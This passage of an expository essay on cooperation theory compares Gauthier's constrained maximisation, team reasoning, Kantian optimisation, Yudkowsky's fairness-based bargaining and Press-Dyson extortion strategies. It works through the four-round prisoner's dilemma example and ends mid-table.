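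### Whether a useful disposition justifies each act

Even if the disposition benefits the agent, its defenders must still justify each act of cooperating when defection would bring more. Parfit (2001) raised this objection by asking how self-interest can justify an act that the agent knows will leave it worse off. According to Parfit, Gauthier answered by revising the self-interest theory. On the revised theory, we should aim to benefit ourselves through our dispositions, and an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for us to have.

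Even if a disposition is wise to adopt, acting on it may not always be wise. An agent may be wise to become the sort that never accepts less than 12, because demanders will then leave it alone. It does not follow that the agent is wise to turn down 9 from a demander that failed to notice this disposition and can no longer change its position. The disposition has already failed to deter that demander, so acting on it only loses the agent a point.

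MacIntosh's objection concerns the order of events, and it applies to keeping agreements as well as to refusing them. In Gauthier's account, agents first shape their own characters, then assess each other's, and finally choose what to do. Before the assessment, an agent benefits from being a constrained maximiser, since other constrained maximisers will then cooperate with it. After the partner has chosen, the disposition can only make the agent pass up the larger payoff. The reasoning that favoured adopting the disposition now favours dropping it and defecting. A partner that foresees this will not cooperate.

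Gauthier could reply that an agent should make its disposition irrevocable. MacIntosh answers that the disposition would then force the agent to cooperate, so cooperating would not be a rational choice. Gauthier could also reply that the agent should compare whole courses of action, since an agent that was going to change its mind would never have won its partner's cooperation. MacIntosh objects that the best course depends on when the agent makes the comparison, and once the partner has chosen, the best course from then on is to defect.

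MacIntosh's own solution is for the agent to change its preferences so that it prefers to cooperate with others that have suitable preferences. It could then cooperate while remaining a straightforward maximiser. This keeps the orthodox theory intact, but the agents no longer face the original payoffs when they act.

Gauthier later proposed a different test. As MacIntosh (2022) reports it from Gauthier's 1994 article "Assure and Threaten", a rational person should neither form nor carry out an intention that she expects to make her life go worse than it would have gone without it. But a person who aims for her life to go as well as possible need not ask of each act whether it best serves that aim.

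An agent that sincerely intends to keep a fair agreement passes this test. By the last round of the four-round case, its partner is cooperating because of that intention. The agent will finish with 12 if it keeps its word, whereas it would have had 8 without the intention. It should therefore cooperate, even though defecting would bring 14. This answers MacIntosh's argument about timing if 12 should be compared with 8. An orthodox theorist will say it should be compared with 14, because the agent can still get 14.

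An intention to refuse slanted terms does worse on the 1994 test. If a demander will not give way, an agent that carries out its refusal gets 8, when without the intention it would have accepted 9. In a single encounter, the refusal fails the test, and Gauthier's agent takes the 9, as an orthodox maximiser would. A standing policy of refusal could still pass if it had won better terms elsewhere. One demander that gives way adds 3 points, which makes up for the 1 point lost in each of three refusals. The test therefore supports keeping fair agreements more firmly than it supports narrow compliance.

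### From constrained maximisation to Pareto-optimisation

*David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports that by 1993 Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his book. He had decided that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and turned to problems of assurance, in which plans and trust matter more than one-off calculation. He also stopped describing rational agents in terms of utility and maximisation, and wrote instead about how they deliberate.

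Gauthier completed the change in "Twenty-Five On", a 2013 article for the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. Constrained maximisation had kept maximising as the aim and added a constraint, but he now rejected the aim itself, calling it a "dogma" that an individual action is rational only if it maximises. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* begins with two simple interactions. In one, maximising agents reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, as if led by Adam Smith's invisible hand, and in the other they do not. Where the invisible hand is absent, a social contract has to coordinate their choices.

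According to Gauthier's formula, which Hurley quotes, the new theory assigns each person a strategy, and together the strategies yield an outcome Pareto-superior to the one best replies would produce, meaning better for at least one person and worse for none. In the four-round case, best replies give each person 8. Mutual cooperation passes this test because it gives each person 12. Cooperating with a refuser fails, since the cooperator gets 0. But the demander's plan also passes, with 9 for one person and 14 for the other.

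Pareto-superiority therefore protects an agent from refusers but not from demanders. Gauthier dealt with demanders by requiring the terms of the contract to be fair as well as efficient. He kept his earlier standard of fairness under a slightly different name, and asked what terms people would accept if, impossibly, they could all choose together how to interact. The acceptable terms are the ones they would have agreed to then, even if a demander now refuses to offer 12.

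Gauthier kept the condition about partners too. In "Twenty-Five On", people act on the common terms provided that their neighbours are similarly cooperative, and they hold back when they cannot tell whether their neighbours are. An agent whose partners will not coordinate on acceptable terms has no joint strategy to carry out, so it is left to pursue its own ends. It would treat refusers much as the constrained maximiser of 1986 did. Best-reply reasoning does lose some of its standing, however, because the earlier theory made it the default and required a special justification for cooperation, while the later theory treats it as a second best for people who could all have done better.

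Mutual gain alone does not make an agreement fair. Suppose farmers pay predators not to raid them. The farmers prefer paying to being raided, and the predators prefer payment to the trouble of raiding, so both sides gain. But the farmers gain only compared with being raided, which the predators had no right to threaten. As Hurley explains it, Gauthier's idea of mutual advantage rules out making oneself better off by making someone else worse off, as the predators do.

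The partner that can attack, described earlier, is a predator of this kind. Its threat secured a deal of 6 and 16, which is better for both sides than an attack but leaves the would-be cooperator worse off than mutual defection would. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier had excluded such bargains by requiring the parties to start from a position that neither had improved for itself by making the other worse off.

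If raids are certain unless the farmers pay, paying may still be their best reply. But they would be paying out of prudence and not under a fair agreement, so it seems they could stop as soon as they were able to defend themselves.

Much therefore depends on the starting point, and critics doubt that rationality alone supplies it. Uzan-Milofsky, writing before the 2013 essays, argued that bargaining for mutual advantage already assumes equal bargaining power. On this view, Gauthier assumed the impartiality he wanted to derive. The same doubt applies to the later theory, because a demander that rejects 12 and 12 has made no error by its own measure.

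*The Gauthier Contract* examines "civic defection", people's withdrawal from public life, and concludes that Gauthier's revised theory offers less guidance in real conditions than he supposed. In a large society, one person's participation makes almost no difference to what the institutions deliver, so the prospect of a better outcome for all gives each person little reason to take part. Citizens are mostly strangers, so they also find it hard to tell who is cooperating. The gap between p and q, which mattered so much in 1986, is still a problem for the revised theory, although that theory is no longer framed in terms of maximising.

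In 2017, Katharine Browne argued that Pareto-optimisation faces a dilemma. If cooperation is rational because it benefits the group, the individual as an individual has no reason to cooperate. If Gauthier avoids that result, he cannot explain why defecting is not rational as well. The second problem can arise in a single round. When one agent defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. No other outcome gives the cooperator more without giving the defector less, so this outcome is Pareto-optimal. An agent that sought only a Pareto-optimal outcome could therefore defect against every partner it expected to cooperate.

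Gauthier's formula excludes this outcome because the cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 2 it would have got from mutual defection. But the defector is better off with 5, and it can ask why the other side's loss should count against its choice. The answer that the two of them do better by cooperating appeals to the pair's interests, which leads back to the first half of Browne's dilemma.

Gauthier's late essay "Friends, Reasons, and Morals" offers the best material for a reply. According to Hurley, Gauthier came to think that individual benefit is only one of several sources of reasons. A person who keeps company with others purely for what it brings is not a true friend, and so misses the benefits of friendship. Morality is similar. People can judge the practice by whether it improves their lives, but they enjoy its benefits only if they treat a promise as a reason in its own right.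 This gives an individual a reason to belong to a cooperative practice and explains why its members do not reconsider each promise by its payoff. It is less useful to an agent that meets a stranger once, since the two may share no practice.

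## The view that one should still do one's part in a joint plan

Gauthier started from individuals who each want to benefit, and he never fully explained why any of them should care about what they could achieve together. Other theorists start by asking which combination of actions would be best for the group as a whole, and they expect each member to do its part. They disagree about what a member should do when some others hold back.

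### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, worked on this problem for utilitarians, who hold that people should bring about the best consequences overall, so his agents aim at the general good and not their own gain. He thought utilitarians were divided between two ideas. According to act-utilitarianism, each person should do whatever has the best consequences given what others are doing. On the rival view, each person should do what would be best if everyone did it.

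His main example has two players, Whiff and Poof, who each decide whether to push a button. The numbers give the overall value of each outcome.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If Poof is not going to push, the best Whiff can do is not push either, which brings 6 instead of 0. The same is true of Poof if Whiff is not going to push. So when neither pushes, both have done what act-utilitarianism requires, but together they have missed an outcome worth 10. Best-reply reasoning can lead to this result even though they have the same goal. The rival view fails in a different case, because it requires Whiff to push even when Poof will not, which brings 0.

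Regan wanted a theory that avoids both failures. He called a theory adaptable if the agents who satisfy it, however many there are, always produce the best consequences they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves. An agent satisfies a theory by actually doing what it requires, not just trying to.

He then proved that no theory can be adaptable if it judges only acts such as pushing and not pushing. Suppose such a theory were adaptable. Anyone who satisfied it would have to be doing the best possible given what the others did, since a group is not doing its best if one member could improve the result alone. So when Poof does not push, Whiff can satisfy the theory only by not pushing, and because the theory judges only acts, not pushing is enough to satisfy it. The same is true of Poof when Whiff does not push. If neither pushes, then both satisfy the theory but produce 6 when they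 could have produced 10, so the theory is not adaptable.

An adaptable theory must therefore require something besides the right act. A trick would do. The theory could tell each player to push if the other does, and otherwise to refrain while thinking of a higher number than the other is thinking of. Both players cannot manage that at once, so the only way for both to satisfy the theory is to push. Regan mentions this trick but dismisses it, because it does nothing to guide anyone to the better outcome. His own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, requires agents to reach their decisions in a certain way:

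1. Be ready to do one's part in the best plan for whoever turns out to be cooperating.
2. Find out who else is willing, understands the situation and can correctly identify the other cooperators.
3. Establish what everyone else will do, or how they would respond to what the cooperators do.
4. Work out the best plan for the cooperators, given the behaviour of the rest.
5. Do one's part in that plan.

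If Whiff and Poof both follow these steps, each finds that the other is willing, and both push. They cannot both satisfy the theory by not pushing, because each would have had to judge a willing partner unwilling. If Poof selfishly refuses, Whiff finds nobody to cooperate with. Like any would-be cooperator in that position, he falls back on act-utilitarianism and does the best he can alone, which is not to push. Regan describes this as cooperating with the empty class, and he recalls Colin Strang's remark that when a lifeboat takes two people to launch, a lone volunteer can only stand and wait.

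The second step looks circular, because each person's list of cooperators depends on everybody else's. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar earlier proposal by Roy Harrod as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan answered with a procedure in which each person draws up a list, strikes off anyone who has made a mistake and goes through the steps again. Nobody has to predict whether the others will push, as long as they know that each will act on their own conclusions.

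Cooperators must also have beliefs about one another's beliefs, and in principle there is no limit to the number of levels. Regan requires only the first few, provided that nobody holds a false belief at a higher level. For everyday use he recommends a rough version, in which each person judges who is willing to cooperate and what the rest will do, then acts on the best plan. In a large population, it is enough to estimate how many people are willing.

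Regan admitted that adaptability has some defects. A perverse partner might become willing to cooperate only if Whiff believed he was unwilling, so Whiff could not form a correct belief about him. Regan was not certain how to answer this, though he thought such cases would be rare. Adaptability also ignores any harm caused by using its procedure. A mad telepath might catch Whiff using the procedure and blow up a department store in response. But no theory avoids every such case. A theory that judges only acts fails in the button-pushing example, and if a theory requires anything more, a telepath could respond to that in the same way.

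### Four people and a shared cost

The difference between serving a group and serving everyone is easier to see with more people. Suppose four people can each contribute to a common project. Each contribution takes 1 from the contributor and returns 0.6 to each of the four, including the contributor. With k contributors, each contributor nets 0.6k − 1 and each non-contributor gets 0.6k.

| Contributors | Each contributor | Each non-contributor | Total for all four |
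|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | – | 5.6 |

An individual maximiser never contributes, because it would give up 1 and get back 0.6 whatever the others did. Suppose two of the four refuse. If the other two choose the plan that is best for them as a pair, both contribute and each gains 0.2 instead of nothing. A single willing person would lose 0.4 by contributing, so two is the smallest group that can gain. The refusers get 1.2 each, and either contributor could get 0.6 instead of 0.2 by dropping out.

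The two willing people have followed Regan's steps with a different aim from that of his own agents, who would also count the benefit to the refusers. Each contribution adds 1.4 to the total, so one of his agents should contribute even if the other three refuse, losing 0.4 while they gain 1.8 between them. The agent needs no partners to do this, and act-utilitarianism also requires it.

Something similar happens in the four-round case if the two agents' points can be added together. The pair gets 4 points a round from mutual defection and 5 from one-sided cooperation, so an agent that wanted the highest total would cooperate with a refuser in every round. When Regan's lone cooperator falls back on act-utilitarianism, it may therefore do the opposite of what self-interest recommends. But adding the points is a large assumption, since each agent's payoffs in game theory are on a separate scale,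 and Regan did not offer a theory of which consequences are good.

### Team reasoning

Bacharach and Sugden separately developed a related idea, called team reasoning, which does not depend on utilitarianism. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?" It works out which combination of actions would best serve the team's objective, then does its own part.

Team reasoning is useful even when the players' interests do not conflict. Sugden imagines two footballers on the same team, one about to pass the ball and the other about to run for it. Each must choose left or right without time to talk. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently. It seems obvious that both should choose right. Yet on best-reply reasoning, the passer should choose right only if the runner will, and the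 runner should choose right only if the passer will. A coach who tells both to go right does not solve the problem for a player who reasons this way, because the instruction gives the other player no better reason to go right.

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. Making the footballers care more about the team would not help, because they already want the same thing. *Team Reasoning* (Karpus and Gold, 2016) points out that replacing the players' own payoffs in Hi-Lo with the team's ranking of the outcomes would not change the structure of the game. Team reasoning therefore differs from altruism, which changes what an agent wants but leaves it asking what it should do given the choices of others.

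Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, present team reasoning as an argument from premises to a conclusion. In its simplest form, an agent belongs to a group in which three things are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The first is that every member identifies with the group, meaning that they see it as a single agent with a single objective. The second is that every member wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible. The third is that one plan achieves it better than any other. The agent concludes that it should do its part in that plan.

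In the prisoner's dilemma, Gold and Sugden assume that the group ranks mutual cooperation above every other outcome, so both players cooperate. The usual argument for defection seems equally valid, but they do not think it contradicts the argument for cooperation, because it presupposes that the agent is the individual rather than the pair. A person cannot reason from both presuppositions at once.

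The conclusion depends on what the group is trying to achieve. Gold's *Team Reasoning* describes two approaches. In the first, the team has its own payoff function, often the average of its members' payoffs. Such a team might sacrifice one member for the good of the rest. Bacharach required only that the team prefer any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, though he expected real teams to apply principles of fairness too. In the second, which Sugden favours, team reasoning is cooperation for mutual advantage, and no player joins a plan that would leave it worse off. Sugden measures advantage relative to the payoff that each player can guarantee itself.

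### Members who may not do their part

Agents often lack common knowledge of who identifies with the group. Bacharach described two forms of team reasoning for such cases. In restricted team reasoning, the reasoners know which members will not take part, treat those members' actions as fixed, and choose the best combination of their own actions, much as Regan's cooperators do. But as Gold explains, Bacharach's reasoners still serve the whole group, including members who do not reason as a team. In the four-person example, two such reasoners would count the refusers' gains as part of their own success.

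How a restricted team reasoner treats a known refuser therefore depends on the group's objective. In one round of the running case, an agent that wants the highest total will cooperate, because that gives a total of 5 instead of 4. An agent that wants the worse-off member to get as much as possible will defect, because cooperating would leave that member (itself) with 0 instead of 2.

Circumspect team reasoning is for agents that don't know who will do their part. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, describes why someone might not. A player may see a prisoner's dilemma as a problem for "us", but if she realizes that her partner could double-cross her, she may see two separate players instead. A circumspect team chooses the plan with the best average result, allowing for the chance that some members won't do their part.

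Suppose each of two members does its part with chance w and otherwise defects, independently of the other. If the plan is to cooperate, both will do so with chance w², exactly one will with chance 2w(1 − w), and neither will with chance (1 − w)². The pair's total is 6, 5 or 4 in these three cases, so the average total is

6w² + 10w(1 − w) + 4(1 − w)² = 4 + 2w.

This is more than the 4 from mutual defection whenever w is above zero, so a team that wants the highest total should adopt the plan no matter how unreliable its members are.

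A team that wants to protect its worst-off member looks at the lower of the two payoffs, which is 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Its average is

3w² + 2(1 − w)² = 5w² − 4w + 2.

If w is above zero, this reaches the 2 from mutual defection only when w is at least 0.8. At w = 0.5 the plan is worth 1.25 to such a team, because half the time one member gets nothing.

Gauthier's constrained maximiser has a threshold of two thirds, which falls between the thresholds of these two teams. The protective team is more cautious because it counts both ways in which one member might exploit the other. Team reasoning can therefore make an agent either more or less willing than Gauthier's to risk cooperating with an unreliable partner.

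Gold explains that in Sugden's version, an agent may commit itself to team reasoning, but the commitment does not affect what the agent does until it has assurance that the others have made it too. Public acts of commitment can provide this assurance, and so can long experience of how people in a population behave. Sugden's agent is ready to do its part but need not want to pursue the group's objective if others do not reciprocate, whereas Bacharach's agent adopts that objective as its own.

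Sugden's agent therefore does not cooperate with a known refuser, or with a stranger it knows nothing about, even if the stranger is equally ready to cooperate and is waiting for the same assurance. In one round, two such agents get 2 each. Two circumspect reasoners that aimed at the highest total would have cooperated, but they would also have cooperated with a refuser they had mistaken for a team member.

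### Acting as one would want everyone to act

An agent could also choose its action without considering what others will do. The economist John Roemer calls one such procedure Kantian optimisation in *How We Cooperate* (2019). In a game where everyone is in the same position, each agent takes the action it would most like everyone to take. In one round of the running case, everyone would get 3 if all cooperated and 2 if all defected, so the agent cooperates. In the four-person example, it contributes because everyone would get 1.4 if all contributed and nothing if no one did.

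When people's positions differ, Roemer had each of them consider everyone changing their actions in the same proportion. Fishers who share a lake are in a Kantian equilibrium if none of them would want everyone's fishing to rise or fall by the same percentage. This procedure explains how people can avoid overfishing when each of them would gain by fishing more. However, it does not account for people who refuse to cooperate. An agent that applied it among refusers would get 0 a round in the running case and lose 0.4 in the four-person example. Roemer thought people needed to trust one another before they would reason this way.

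Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, described an agent that is only partly Kantian. It puts some weight on what it would get if its partner acted as it does, and the remaining weight on what it will actually get. Call the Kantian weight κ, a number between 0 and 1. Against a defector in the running case, cooperating is worth

(1 − κ) × 0 + κ × 3 = 3κ,

while defecting is worth 2 whatever κ is. The agent therefore cooperates even with a defector once κ reaches 2/3. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + 2κ, which is 5 − 3κ. The threshold is again 2/3. With these payoffs, then, the agent cooperates either with everyone or with no one, so it is not a conditional cooperator.

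The Kantian comparison is part of what this agent values, so the agent need not believe that its choice will affect its partner's. Binmore's complaint about magical reasoning therefore does not apply to it.

But the agent might instead be choosing a rule for all four rounds, in which case it can do better against a refuser. Everyone would get 12 if everyone always cooperated or everyone played tit-for-tat. Against a refuser, constant cooperation brings 0 and tit-for-tat brings 6. The partly Kantian agent therefore values tit-for-tat at 6 + 6κ and constant cooperation at only 12κ. Tit-for-tat also beats constant defection, which is worth 8, when κ is above one third.

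An agent that could recognise refusers in advance could follow a still better rule and cooperate only with partners that follow the same rule. This rule earns 8 against a refuser and would earn everyone 12 if everyone adopted it. A Kantian can so endorse conditional cooperation, and the case for cooperating with a refuser arises only when the agent must choose between two unconditional actions. Kantian reasoning therefore supports self-sacrifice much less than the single-round calculation suggests.

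Alger and Weibull also found that, when agents cannot see one another's preferences, the weight evolution favours depends on how strongly agents tend to meet their own kind. If agents meet at random, evolution favours a weight of zero. It favours a weight of two thirds only if agents have a strong tendency to meet their own kind, so partly Kantian agents are unlikely to evolve where refusers are as easy to meet as cooperators.

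### Why an individual should take the group's standpoint

In *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018), Browne pointed out that team reasoning may explain what members should do once they think of themselves as a team, but it does not show that an individual is rational to become a team reasoner. This matters little for the footballers, since neither could gain by departing from the plan. But in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps reasoning individually while its partner reasons as a team gets 5 instead of 3.

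Bacharach thought that people reason as a team when they see a problem as "ours", and that they do not choose to see it that way. Karpus and Gold compare this to a picture that can be seen as a goblet or as two faces, but not as both at once. A person is more likely to see a problem as "ours" when everyone could do better than in some equilibrium of the game, and less likely when one player could profit by double-crossing the other. The prisoner's dilemma has both features. Bacharach's view may explain why people facing the same payoffs behave differently, but it does not help someone who can see the problem either way decide which to act on.

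Sugden thinks people can choose to reason as a team, but that they cannot use instrumental rationality to decide whether to do so. Instrumental reasoning looks for the best means to an agent's goals, so people must first settle whether the agent is the individual or the team. The philosopher Susan Hurley (not the Hurley who reviewed Gauthier's essays) held that individuals should adopt whichever unit of agency best achieves their own goals. Gold reports the objection that if groups can be agents too, it is unclear why this choice should depend on the individual's goals.

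Hurley's proposal has another difficulty in the prisoner's dilemma. An individual best achieves its own goals if its partner reasons as a member of the team and it does not. It therefore has a self-interested reason to become a team reasoner only if that affects how others treat it. This returns to Gauthier's argument about dispositions and raises the same doubts about whether agents can tell how others are disposed to act.

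Sugden argues that Gauthier's constrained maximisation is best read as a form of team reasoning. Two constrained maximisers that cooperate in the last round are carrying out their parts in a joint plan that benefits them both, rather than making their best replies to each other. Sugden calls this version of team reasoning contractarian because it depends on mutual benefit, and pragmatic because Gauthier defends the reasoning by its results.

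Gauthier did not see his theory in this way. In his 1975 paper "Coordination", he rejected David Hodgson's view that the players of Hi-Lo must choose their combination of actions jointly, and held that individual maximisers could solve such games. In one of his examples, a woman is travelling from Leicester to London in 1910, and a friend has agreed to meet her train. Too late to get in touch, they both realise that two trains arrive at the same time, at different stations. Gauthier thought they might both settle on the Midland Railway, because its service was more frequent and therefore came to mind first. Neither of them cares which railway it is, but settling on the same one lets them meet.

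In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier gave up best-reply reasoning for the prisoner's dilemma but kept it for coordination games. Sugden finds this distinction hard to sustain. Thomas Schelling had argued that players looking for a meeting place should follow whatever clue they can both recognise, because they need some rule to do better than chance. This argument justifies following the clue by its results, much as Gauthier justifies constrained maximisation. Sugden therefore recommends applying Gauthier's cooperative principles to both kinds of game.

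This reading helps to explain why Gauthier's agent keeps a fair agreement when it could get 14 by breaking it. While the agent reasons as a member of the pair, it does not consider what it could gain by betraying its partner. But Browne's question remains, because the reading does not explain why the agent should reason as a member of the pair at that moment. The reading also does not support cooperating with refusers, since Gauthier's joint plans include only those willing to carry them out.

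### Exploitation by refusers and demanders

Karpus and Gold acknowledge that Bacharach's team reasoners may end up worse off than if they had reasoned as individuals, for example by cooperating with someone who defects. In the running case, an agent that aims at the highest total has still succeeded, because the refuser gains more than the agent loses. Critics of utilitarianism object to that aim. Gold cites John Rawls's complaint that it neglects the separateness of persons. A larger total is little comfort to an agent that bears all the losses while another gets all the gains.

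Aiming at the total can also reward people for refusing. Regan describes 100 people who can secure a benefit if at least 60 of them take part. If 40 refuse, his theory requires all of the other 60 to take part, provided the benefit is worth their effort, so anyone who wants to avoid the work has a reason to become known as unwilling. His third step offers some protection because it requires cooperators to consider how others would respond to them, as well as what the others are doing now. If some of the 40 would join rather than see the project fail, the best plan may be to stop covering for them. The third step offers no protection against people who would still refuse even if the project would fail without them.

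Sugden's requirement of assurance protects an agent from refusers more reliably, but no version of team reasoning described here protects it from demanders. Suppose again that a demander will accept only 9 for the agent and 14 for itself. If both reasoned as a team and aimed at the highest total or at the best result for the worse-off member, they would choose 12 each. But once the agent takes the demander's position as fixed, the 9 and 14 split is better than 8 each on either standard. The split also meets Sugden's test of mutual advantage, because each side gets more than the 8 it can guarantee itself.

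Changing the group's objective will not help. Under Bacharach's minimal condition, a team must prefer any outcome that is better for every member, and both agents do better under the slanted plan than with no agreement. So an agent that considers only the outcomes of this one bargain and judges them by what is best for the pair must accept the 9.

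## The view that one should hold out for fair terms

The orthodox maximiser and the team reasoner both accepted the slanted plan because, taken on its own, a deal worth 9 is better than a fallback worth 8. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, reached the opposite conclusion in the essay the four-round case comes from, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He imagined two agents that know each other's source code and can use this knowledge to bind themselves, and he thought it obvious that a rational agent would turn down a deal worth 9 to itself and 14 to the other.

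His argument is about the agent's policy, not about one bargain. Partners that can predict an agent's response will offer a known maximiser only 9, but those that want a deal will offer 12 to an agent that refuses anything less. Some demanders may be unable to change their position, but the gain from one that gives way offsets the losses from three that don't, so refusing is the better policy if more than one in four would give way.

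This argument supports holding out, but not for 12 in particular. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a responder that would predictably reject anything less than $9 of the $10. A proposer that plays best replies will offer it $9. By the same reasoning, an agent in the four-round case could insist on 14 for itself and so become a demander. If both agents reason this way, each will try to commit first, and Yudkowsky knew of no formal solution to that contest. He used the idea of a fair outcome to give both sides a point at which to stop demanding more.

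### A fair outcome and the steps below it

The 2013 proposal takes the fair outcome as given, since payoffs have no common scale on which to split them evenly. Under its rule, an agent should accept less than its fair payoff only if the other side also gets less than its own fair payoff. If bargaining fails, the agent should do worse than in the equilibrium without agreement only if the other side does too. The slanted plan breaks the first part of the rule because it gives the demander 14 instead of 12. A partner could also extract a deal of 6 and 16 by threatening to attack, and that deal breaks both parts.

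The rule allows compromise with a partner that honestly disagrees about what is fair. Suppose the partner thinks that 11 for the agent and 13 for itself would be fair. If the agent agreed to that, it would give others a reason to adjust their ideas of fairness in their own favour. But it can safely agree to 10 for itself and 11 for the partner, because the partner then gets less than the 12 it could have had on the agent's terms. The partner can agree for the same reason, since the agent gets less than the 11 that the partner considers fair. Both get less than they think they deserve, but more than 8.

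Each agent would prepare a list of outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides. Yudkowsky's example runs from 100 each to 98 and 99, then to 96 and 98. If neither agent's idea of fairness is too extreme, the two lists should meet. If they do not, the agents get the fallback.

Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler compromise, in which each side gets what the other thinks is fair for it. In the example, the agent would get 11 and its partner 12, so both would do better than with 10 and 11. Other commenters objected that the partner would then get 12 however little it thought the agent deserved, so a spiteful partner could reduce the agent's payoff, or threaten to, without reducing its own. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a partner that lowers the agent's payoff always loses something too, and even a tiny loss is enough to discourage this. One commenter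 expected agents that understood each other well to make that loss smaller and smaller, which would bring them close to Armstrong's outcome.

### Accepting unfair offers at random

In the 2016 version, a lottery replaces the list. The responder in the ultimatum game accepts any offer of at least $5. It accepts a lower offer of q dollars with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

An offer of $4 therefore has an 83% chance of being accepted. The proposer keeps $6 if it is, so it averages just under $5, slightly less than it would have got by offering an even split. The responder averages about $3.32, whereas it would have got nothing if it refused every offer below $5.

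The same method works in the four-round case. If the would-be cooperator accepts the slanted plan with probability a, the demander averages 8 + 6a, which is less than 12 when a is below two thirds.

| Partner's proposal (agent, partner) | Agent must accept less often than | Agent's average at that limit | Partner's average at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 and 12.2 | 95% | 11.5 | 12 |
| 10.5 and 13 | 80% | 10 | 12 |
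| 9 and 14 | 67% | 8.67 | 12 |

(The middle proposal amounts to tossing a coin to decide whether the partner may defect once. The top one gives the partner a one in ten chance of doing so.)

Against the slanted plan, the agent averages about 8.67, slightly more than the 8 it would get by refusing outright, and the demander still gains nothing by its demand. The advantage is much larger when the disagreement is small. A partner that sincerely thinks 11.7 and 12.2 is fair will get its deal about 95% of the time. If both sides refused anything short of their own ideal, a difference of a few tenths of a point would leave them with 8 each.

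Even if a demander sincerely believes that 9 and 14 is fair, the talks fail one time in three. Compared with certain acceptance, the demander loses 2 points on average and the agent loses a third of a point. These losses do not correct any attempt at exploitation, because there was none. The agent accepts them because treating sincere demanders more gently would also reward those that only pretend to be sincere.

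The right probability also depends on how other agents behave. Yudkowsky considers responders that accept $3 seven times in ten, so that offering $3 earns the proposer $4.90 on average, less than an even split. If more than one in fourteen responders are "doves" that accept $3 nine times in ten, offering $3 earns more than an even split. In the four-round case, if a fifth of agents accept any gain, the rest must accept the slanted plan less than 58% of the time to deter demands for it. Once two thirds of agents accept any gain, the rest cannot deter those demands even by refusing every time.

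A demander may also be able to try elsewhere. Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that a worse deal does not deter a buyer who can go next door and get the same deal again. If a rejected demander can approach one more agent that follows the same rule, both agents must accept less than about 42% of the time to deter it. If it can keep trying without losing anything, no fixed probability of acceptance above zero will deter it.

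*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer used the method at work. Before a performance review, the writer told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, but that there was only a 90% chance of staying if the rating was average and a 70% chance if it was below average. The rating was average, so the writer rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was to stay. The boss did not see the roll, so the arrangement depended on trust.

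Commenters on that account pointed out that a firm threshold gives a rational proposer the same incentive to be fair. A lottery might even encourage an over-optimistic proposer to gamble on an unfair offer. They also noted that whoever commits first has the advantage. If a proposer has already committed to an offer, the responder's published probabilities come too late to change it.

Yudkowsky would have the agent respond in the same way to a commitment that someone designed. A proposer facing a program that rejects anything below $9 should offer $9 no more than 55% of the time, because otherwise others would have a reason to build such programs. Nobody designed a field to yield a poor harvest, so a farmer has no reason to refuse the grain. The distinction between designed commitments and natural conditions helps with demanders, but an agent may not know whether a partner's fixed position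 is a bargaining tactic. Parfit's objection also still applies, because an agent loses a point it could have had each time it refuses an immovable demander.

### Extortion in repeated play

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose unequal terms through its pattern of play, without announcing them. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains their proof that a strategy based only on the previous round can force a linear relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs.

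Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, give the general formula. If the extortioner averages s₁ a round and its partner s₂, the extortioner can ensure that

s₁ − P = χ(s₂ − P),

where P is the payoff from mutual defection and χ is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. Its gain over mutual defection is then χ times its partner's gain, whatever the partner does. The slanted plan gives the demander a gain of 6 and the other side a gain of 1, so it corresponds to χ = 6.

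With the payoffs of the four-round case, the strategy for χ = 6 can be very simple. After its partner cooperates, the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.75. After its partner defects, it always defects. Each act of cooperation costs the agent that performs it 2 points and gives the other agent 3. If the partner cooperates in a share y of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.75y, and their average gains over mutual defection are

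extortioner: 3y − 2(0.75y) = 1.5y

partner: 3(0.75y) − 2y = 0.25y.

The ratio is 6 to 1 for every value of y above zero, so the partner can change the size of both gains but not their ratio. A partner that only wants to maximise its own payoff will cooperate in every round, because its gain, 0.25y, is largest when y is 1. It then averages 2.25 and the extortioner 3.5, or 9 and 14 over four rounds. When two such extortioners meet, each returns only three quarters of the other's cooperation, so cooperation dies out and both average 2.

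Whether the partner gives in depends on which player adapts. Press and Dyson's extortioner keeps its strategy fixed while its partner looks for the best reply. Chen and Fu reversed this, fixing the partner's strategy and letting the extortioner choose its extortion ratio, χ. They found several classes of "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. Its best choice is then to lower χ to 1, which divides the gains equally.

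A forgiving version of tit-for-tat follows the same rule whatever the running payoffs are. It always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it cooperates after one in ten of its partner's defections.

| Share of cooperation the extortioner returns | χ | Extortioner's average against a maximiser | Extortioner's average against forgiving tit-for-tat |
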